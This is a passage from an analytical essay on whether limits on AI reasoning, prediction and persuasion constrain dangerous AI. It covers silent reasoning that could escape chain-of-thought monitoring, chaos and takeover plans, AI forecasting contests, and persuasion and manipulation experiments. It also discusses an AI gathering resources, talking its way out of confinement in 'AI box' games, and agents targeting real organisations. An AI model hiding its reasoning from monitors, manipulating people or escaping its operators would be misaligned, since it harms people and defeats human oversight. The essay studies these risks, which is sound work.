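Xu and colleagues think this still supports monitoring, because developers do not usually train models on hidden reasoning steps. If models cannot discover long silent strategies on their own, they will have to write out complex plans unless someone teaches them those strategies. But ordinary training differs considerably from the star-graph experiments. It includes easy and hard versions of many kinds of problem, which may give a model the graded practice that Xu and colleagues deliberately withheld. Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten chains of thought, since every token costs money. Training a model to do written steps internally would leave its opaque serial depth unchanged, so a company could report the same depth each year while its models learned to do more reasoning silently.

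### Newer models without a chain of thought

Xu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the limit would suddenly disappear in the strongest models. More recent tests of Astra give some reason to doubt this. Independent testers compared it with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of tasks, allowing no written reasoning beyond the answer, and Astra did at least as well on 33 of them. On a task that required a chain of up to ten look-ups, GPT-5.5 was 63 per cent accurate and Astra 100 per cent. Astra also scored 77 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 78 per cent on chess puzzles, compared with 34 per cent.

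Following ten look-ups is similar to working backwards through a star graph, but the task may specify which chain to follow, so success is better evidence that Astra can carry out a method than that it can discover one. Astra's progress was also uneven. It solved only 31 per cent of sudoku puzzles, up from 25 per cent, and 15 per cent of KenKen puzzles, which are grids with arithmetic clues. The testers had to rely on OpenAI's interface to confirm that the model was not reasoning in hidden text. The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 answers.

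A further test shows that silent reasoning can improve with almost no added depth. When the testers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers gave the model more tokens at which to calculate in parallel, though they contained no useful information and added no layers. Opaque serial depth limits only the length of a chain of reasoning, so it does not capture this kind of improvement.

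None of these results gives a number of steps at which a real plan becomes dangerous. A step in a star graph is one look-up, but a step in a burglary might be "get past the alarm", which could take one look-up for someone who knows the default code and hundreds for someone who has never seen the alarm. Training can combine a familiar sequence into a single step, so a model may need very little unwritten planning to do something it has read about many times. It may also not need a plan at all. A model could copy every password it found during a long job by deciding afresh each time, without a long chain of reasoning. Working out how to defeat an unfamiliar security system would be much harder to do without writing anything down.

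## Does an unpredictable world keep AI planning near human level?

An AI's plan may fail if people, markets and machines do not respond as it expects, however many steps ahead it can plan. If nobody can predict those responses far ahead, a much more intelligent planner may gain little from its intelligence. For this reason, Barak and Edelman expect an AI's advantage in strategy to shrink over longer horizons. How much protection unpredictability offers depends on how quickly predictions fail and how much an AI would need them.

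### How quickly predictions fail

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at rate λ, the error after time *t* is δe^(λ*t*). A forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time *T* at which that happens gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days (so λ is about 0.35 per day), and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate add about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and so extend the forecast by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. An AI might invent the better instruments, but greater intelligence alone can't change λ.

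This formula may be too generous for the weather. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids can't be predicted beyond a fixed horizon, however much the initial measurements improve. This can happen if errors grow faster at smaller scales, because each refinement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never exceed ten days. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe simulations in which tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Forecasts are already useful for about ten days, so people with computers do seem fairly close to the limit for weather.

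### Which systems are chaotic

Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* questions the assumption that a superintelligence could excel at almost anything. They argue that people can have little room for improvement at a task either because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that no mind could do it well. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), illustrates this with games. Most children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, while computers have shown that it is possible to play chess much better than people do. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times first. A machine could still beat a human player by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

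The researchers have different degrees of confidence about different systems.

| System | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Weather, including hurricanes and droughts | Chaotic; detailed forecasts fail after about ten days |
| Solar storms | Chaotic, because turbulence in the sun's atmosphere causes them |
| Flow of rock in the Earth's mantle | Perhaps chaotic, but too slow to limit predictions on a human timescale |
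| Road traffic | Sometimes chaotic, though engineers try to design roads that prevent it |
| Financial markets | Probably chaotic to some extent, but patterns also vanish once traders exploit them |
| Human brains | Both chaotic and orderly behaviour, at nearly every scale |
| Whole societies | Plausibly both |

Most of the evidence about chaos in brains comes from small parts of them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which the retina responds the same way to each flash of light below nine flashes a second, but responds chaotically above 15. Recordings from the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. If the relevant parts of a brain are chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

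People are still predictable in some respects. Most employees will turn up for work tomorrow, whatever their individual neurons do. In simpler chaotic systems, the overall statistics also remain predictable when the details do not, so we can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing the temperature on 9 July. But in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably too, and Heninger and Johnson suspect that some important human behaviour is impossible to predict.

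Chaos rules out takeover plans that require an AI to predict every link in a long chain of events, which no mind could do. In one such plan, an AI says something to its operator, who then speaks to a colleague in a slightly different tone, and the chain eventually leads to factories that build deadly machines. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's fears depend on such a plan, and it doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

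### Steering instead of predicting

A planner that cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. A person balancing a broom on its end can't easily predict where it will fall, but can keep it upright by moving their hand whenever it starts to tip. According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, sent before the errors grow too large. If an error doubles every two days and a controller fully corrects it every day, the error grows by at most about 41 per cent between corrections. The controller could continue for years without forecasting more than a day ahead.

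How well this works depends on what the controller can observe and change. If the chaos in a brain begins with individual atoms, steering that brain completely would require atomic-scale signals inside the skull more than once a second. A company is much easier to steer because its managers can check the week's sales and change prices the next day, and an AI could do the same every hour.

An AI that can send only one message before someone cuts it off cannot correct its mistakes, so its plan must work on the first attempt. Unpredictability therefore protects well against a single clever move, but much less well against an AI that people leave running with access to money, computers or staff, which can correct its plan as it goes. Each correction does give people another chance to notice what the AI is doing and change their own plans in response.

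A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay offered a different reply. If a chaotic system can only move within a limited range, its long-run behaviour eventually stops depending on where it began, so early planning achieves nothing. Wealth and technology are not yet near any such limit, and they have kept growing over long periods. An AI that cannot predict what the world will look like in ten years can still expect money, hardware and better tools to be useful then.

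Barak answered that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, because noise disrupts complicated rules more. That may well be right, but "gather resources" is a simple rule, and an AI could gain from following it more effectively than people do. If its resources grew 1 per cent a week faster than its rivals', they would increase relative to theirs by a factor of about 1.7 in a year and 13 in five years, even if the AI never planned more than a week ahead. This assumes that it doesn't run out of opportunities and that nobody stops it, and both assumptions become less likely to hold as it grows.

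Even where prediction matters, people may be far below the limit of what is predictable. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that enough fast, clever, human-like minds working together would far outdo humanity without being omniscient. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says that there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted, but that nobody yet knows where it is.

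### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Forecasting contests can help locate that ceiling. If the best people have nearly reached it, AI should catch up with them and then improve very little. Questions about past events make poor tests, because a model may have seen the answers. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes such leaks as a persistent problem in geopolitical forecasting, and cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably solve it. The main contests therefore use questions about events that have not happened yet.

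ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two types of question. Dataset questions come from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, while market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. The benchmark converts the Brier score *B* (here in the version where always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25) into an index:

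Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √*B*).

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI on market questions in April 2026. They scored 80.3 and the highest-scoring AI scored 75.8, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and has them search for up-to-date information. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

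Cassi led the superforecasters only narrowly on market questions, by 76.6 to 75.6 in August, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and their score had fallen from 80.3 only because the benchmark rescales its index as new questions come in. Just 57 of their market questions had been resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute itself considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, says the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams.

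The market scores are also a weaker measure of independent judgement than they seem, because most entrants, including the superforecasters, could see a recent market price for each question. Dominus calculates that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat it after he allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it.

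The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. From January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions, ranging from elections to Tesla's deliveries. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

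| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The overall difference between the professionals and the bots in spring 2026 was small enough to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −4.9 to 2.4). The results for each question type are less reliable, since only nine questions were multiple choice. The professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals had a clearer advantage as individuals, with nine of the ten finishing above every bot.

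Bots have also risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup, but a bot won it on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

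A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the questions cover no more than about four months. The entrants are also not necessarily the best in the world. The win shows that a bot can beat a strong field, but the team comparison is better evidence of how AI compares with trained people.

These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. The best systems have so far roughly matched trained humans, which the prediction allows. The contests also mix geopolitics with finance, health and technology, and the professional team still finished slightly ahead of the bots.

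Still, the results cast doubt on the prediction. AI closed almost the whole gap with the professional team in about a year, and it will soon be ahead unless it stops improving at roughly its present level. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that even general-purpose models with a standard prompt could pass its professionals by mid-2027. A clear and repeated lead over a well-organised human team on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction. If AI forecasters stayed about level with such teams for several years while models kept improving at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good evidence for a low ceiling.

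AI shows some signs of having room to improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, notes that AI agents still cannot read some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix. The agents can also do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents Ethiopia's election board had published. Much of the advantage here comes from diligence, such as reading more documents, which chaos does not prevent.

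An AI that forecasts only as accurately as humans could still plan better than they do, because its forecasts are cheaper and faster. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A planner could get forecasts for hundreds of possible actions and keep only the most promising.

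### Forecasts that a plan would need

A planner needs to predict what will happen *if* it takes a particular action. AI may be worse at this than at answering the questions in most forecasting contests, which ask whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best people but would not guess by how much.

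Planners also need to tell causes from correlations. Cities with more police may have more crime because crime led them to hire police, so a correct forecast based on that pattern would be a poor guide to what hiring more officers would do. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result, which nobody can do with a real country.

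Forecasts over several years are even harder to assess, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for these forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best forecasters, human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Their usual method of starting from historical rates may work badly when a field is changing fast.

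### Tests of strategy over time

Games and simulated businesses test whether an AI can pursue a goal while other people or events keep disrupting its plans. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so each has to guess who will keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scoring more than twice the human average and ranking in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero made new predictions of the other players' moves each turn and revised its plan, so it never needed to foresee the whole game. However, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a small board, and its players can't call the police or switch an opponent off, as people might in the real world.

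*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for months. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, against about $840 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that failed badly, often because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of context does not seem to explain them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was averaging about $8,000 over a simulated year in a revised version of the test.

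AI forecasters have also made money in real markets. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This return was not typical, as it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and a person was involved throughout. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the developer said he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

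## Is there a ceiling on how far AI can persuade people?

An AI that makes good plans may still need people to carry them out, and people can refuse. Those who doubt that superpersuasion is possible, such as Bryan Caplan, rely mostly on argument and everyday experience. Since late 2024, researchers have run large experiments in which language models try to change people's opinions or get them to sign, donate or invest. The models now beat expert human persuaders at some of these tasks, but none of the tasks comes close to what a takeover would require.

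### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Anyone who listens to other people risks believing a mistake or a lie. If listening usually harmed people, they would stop doing it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues therefore argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). He concludes that people check a message against what they already believe, and trust its source more if the source seems competent and well-meaning. In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, he makes the bolder claim that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council. Harkness (2020) retells one of his examples, that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches left most people unconvinced.

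Research on election campaigns gives some support to the idea of a ceiling on persuasion. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) bases the conclusion in its title on 59 randomised experiments. Traditions of Conflict's review of *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that this makes deception rare or usually unsuccessful.

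Failed propaganda and weak advertisements are poor evidence about how persuasive a conversation can be, because people can't get replies to their objections from a poster. Even people who are vigilant in the way Mercier describes can be persuaded. They should take a message seriously if it comes with good arguments from a source that seems to know the subject, and a language model can keep producing arguments for as long as they keep reading.

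### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants in the treatment group rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so a ten-point effect means that average agreement was ten points higher, not that one person in ten changed sides.

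Chatting with people was more persuasive than showing them a 200-word argument, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
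| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness rises by 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, it would take roughly 160 times as much computing power to match the gain between the two versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in their later training. Such training can also make up for small size. Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about six points to nine when a second model chose its replies, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o. Controls on the largest models would therefore do little to stop people from getting persuasive AI.

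The researchers gave models a participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point to the persuasive effect, which is evidence against the idea that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak point. Months of private messages might help more than a short questionnaire, but the experiments did not test that.

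Facts mattered much more. The researchers gave the models eight different instructions, several of them based on theories of persuasion, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than telling the models to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasive effect.

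Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and became no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that tries to produce a great many facts runs out of true ones.

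Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of the methods they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Untested methods might persuade more, so this is not an upper limit. They mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments did not find such a limit.

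### AI against expert persuaders

Those experiments had no human persuaders to compare with the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three used the same kind of 0-to-100 rating, and the researchers told the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with information. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

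The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. Nineteen professional canvassers also took part, and half of them had held at least 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each expert group could win £1,000.

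| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their results improved only slightly, which could have been due to chance. The last row of the table compares them with the AI in their own experiment, where the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after coaching.

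Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each human's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called an earlier version of these results "definitive" (Clark, in *Import AI 462*), which seems fair for short text conversations between strangers about public policy. Even after selection, prizes and coaching, the human groups stayed below ten points. AI did better, as it has in chess and protein folding, so the human plateau was not the limit of what could be done in a quarter of an hour.

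### Volume, not a secret technique

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length and wait about as long as a debater before sending them, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

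The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, down from 37. On 100-point scales, people rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned almost 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as far. They also found it more human, although it persuaded them less, which counts against the idea that an AI must be bad at persuading people if it is obviously a machine.

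Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. In Mercier's account, listeners compare a message with what they already know, but this gives little protection when the subject is unfamiliar and they don't look anything up.

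The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The figures for the coached debaters imply that they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. Each of their claims may have been more persuasive, with the unrestricted AI beating them by sending far more. The restriction also changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show whether more text persuades people by giving them more reasons to agree or by leaving them less time to think of objections.

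This result offers some support for a ceiling. The AI used the most ordinary method of persuasion, and nothing suggests that it had found a hidden weakness in the human mind. Adding more claims should also bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained about four points, so if each tripling adds the same amount, the next four points would take about 110 claims. The AI was already sending around 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read at a normal pace, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would want to spend 24 minutes reading three times as much text.

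It is little comfort that an AI only ties with experts when it has to work at their speed, because speed is part of its advantage. Outside the laboratory, a platform could limit the length and speed of messages from the bots it knows about, but someone using a bot to deceive people would try to evade the limit. An AI can also send 300 words in a second to thousands of people at once, at almost no cost, and it doesn't need a secret technique if the familiar one keeps working.

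### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinion of a policy may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, or about one extra signature for every five to eight conversations.

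The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it came last of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best was a mixture of all the strategies, at 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the two tasks involve different people. Opinions moved most among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted.

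Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group. Claude, which the researchers had told to explain what individual donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

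Canvassers are more used to talking than typing, so they may have been less persuasive in text than in speech. The researchers also did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so the evidence that its advantage comes from volume concerns only opinions. Given the results for petitions, something other than volume may matter when people give money.

Neither result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Signing a petition one agrees with takes only a minute, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to using donations as a test.

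Google DeepMind's experiments come a little closer to the kind of influence that worries people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their view of a policy, steering an investment towards a safe or a risky fund, or making them prefer one of two food supplements. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

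In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked it to use them, and 8.8 per cent when they had not. Yet the model changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Instructions to manipulate helped on one measure in finance and one in health, but made no clear difference to most outcomes. Persuasion tended to be less successful when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it cast other people as enemies. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

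Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance, where it also persuaded more people to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. The bonus could have doubled or halved, so staking it was not plainly against their interest. The model did not significantly increase donations in the policy task or spending on the supplements. It did worst in health, where the cards were unusually convincing and so harder to beat. The experiments did not include a skilled human manipulator, so they do not show how Gemini would compare with one.

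### How long the effects last

Much of AI's effect on opinions fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the contest with experts by asking 2,782 participants for their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months, when people had a new bonus to give away or keep.

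A lasting change of almost two points from a single chat is still notable, but a campaign would first have to get people to take part, and researchers paid the participants in these experiments. If a campaign contacted a million people and one in a hundred stayed for the whole conversation, the average opinion among the million would shift by about 0.13 points at first, with 0.02 points remaining after ten months. Participants in the 2025 study could have left after two exchanges with their full fee but stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting enough to continue.

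Scarce attention is a much weaker obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Such a company could influence its users without seeking them out, and could return to a subject before the effect wore off. These experiments didn't test repeated conversations in which an AI tried to build on earlier ones about the same issue, so they don't show whether the effects would add up or people would get tired of it.

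For some purposes, fading does not matter. A person who regrets giving away a password the next morning has still given it away.

### Harder cases

Experiments cannot easily test the most dangerous kind of persuasion, because no ethics board would let researchers talk people into seriously harming themselves or others. The experiments involved sums of a pound or a few pounds, and behaviour that was legal and easy. An AI's lead over human persuaders in those conditions might grow with more serious requests, if better arguments matter more when people think hard. It might equally disappear, if nobody's arguments would be enough.

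In fraud, people act against their own interests, but it is hard to use as a measure of persuasive skill because a fraudster does not need to persuade a typical person. Suppose a chatbot conversation costs ten pence to run and one target in 5,000 sends £1,000. The fraudster spends £500 and steals £1,000. With human callers at £3 a conversation, the fraudster would lose £14,000 at the same success rate. AI could therefore make fraud much more common without being any better at it than a human swindler, so a rise in AI fraud would not by itself show that anyone had become easier to persuade.

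Most participants in the experiments also had no particular reason to be on guard. A system trying to escape its operators' control would face people who knew it was an AI and had orders not to help it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but knowing that an AI wrote a message is different from knowing that the AI is trying to trick you.

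The closest things to tests of persuasion on wary people are informal games called the "AI box" experiments, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person, through text alone, to let him out. Some people take these games as evidence that even an AI of human ability could talk its way out. *levels of superpersuasion* objects that the other players knew they were exchanging messages with Yudkowsky and had nothing dangerous to guard, and that people in real prisons seldom talk their way out. But prisons do not normally let one guard release an inmate because of a good argument, so the comparison supports the sceptic only if an AI's guards have similar procedures.

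Another informal test was run on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. A writer set up a market on whether other users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try hard to settle it as "no". Threats and cat pictures did not persuade him. He gave in on the last day, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and one of them, whom he had met in person, had told him about a side bet with his son. He was one person in a game with low stakes, but the case fits the sceptics' point that people are often persuaded by being offered something in return. He also noticed that whenever one side pressed him harder, the other side did too. An AI that campaigned openly for something would probably meet the same resistance.

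Long relationships could affect AI's persuasive power more than anything else on this list. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that humanlike systems would become more persuasive by forming ongoing relationships with their users. In the contest with experts, both the AI and the experts were strangers to the people they were persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between friends can be unusually effective, so the AI might lose its lead against someone the listener knows and trusts. But someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every evening for a year may place that trust in the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health among the settings their experiments did not cover.

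Some people have become deluded during long conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that a system can affect a vulnerable person far more over weeks than any experiment has found in 15 minutes. They are weaker evidence that AI can persuade people, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever a troubled person says may help them towards a belief that nobody chose. An AI with a plan would have to lead a particular person to a particular act.

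### Where the evidence falls on the ladder

The experiments measure how far opinions move or how many people comply with a small request. The ladder of persuasive power, which runs from an unconvincing salesman to complete control of someone's body, mainly ranks how much a persuader can get people to do. An AI can therefore beat every human in an experiment without showing persuasive power above the ladder's second level.

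| Level | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | AI has passed this level in text conversations |
| 2. Ordinary human | Strong when the rivals are strangers, including experts; none when they are friends or family |
| 3. Charismatic leader | None; nobody tried to give participants a new purpose in life |
| 4a. A leader's appeal, adapted to each of a great many people | AI can talk to many people at once, but adapting to the person added less than a point |
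| 4b. Incomprehensible methods | None; the number of claims accounts for most of the AI's lead |
| 5. Arbitrary control | None |

The donation result does not suggest that the AI was irresistibly persuasive. It raised 21 pence per person from people who each had a free pound to spend, while professionals raised less than seven pence. The result could still be called superpersuasion in a narrow sense, since the AI raised more than three times as much as the professionals did.

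Level 4a is the hardest to judge. By the ladder's definition, an AI would first have to be as persuasive with individuals as a charismatic leader, and there is no sign of that yet. But an AI that talks to a hundred million people could have considerable influence even at level 2. It could nudge many of them slightly in one direction, or look for the few who were already close to doing what it wanted. The average person's resistance hardly matters to the second approach, which resembles the petition experiments, where existing supporters were persuaded to sign.

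Researchers could learn more about the limits of AI persuasion by asking people to give up larger amounts of money. The same AI and the same canvassers could ask for part of a £1 bonus, then part of £20, then a day's pay. Participants would be warned beforehand that whoever is asking has an interest in the outcome. If the AI's lead over the canvassers shrank as the amount rose, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. If the lead held steady or grew, sceptics would need a new reason to think that self-interest sets a limit.

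## Does serious harm require abilities above these limits?

Limits on memory, planning or persuasion protect people only from harms that need more of those abilities than AI systems have. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own over many steps) targeted real organisations and people during two tests. They did this without deep insight, a long plan or unusual persuasiveness. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, so they show only what ordinary abilities can do at the lower end of the scale of harm.

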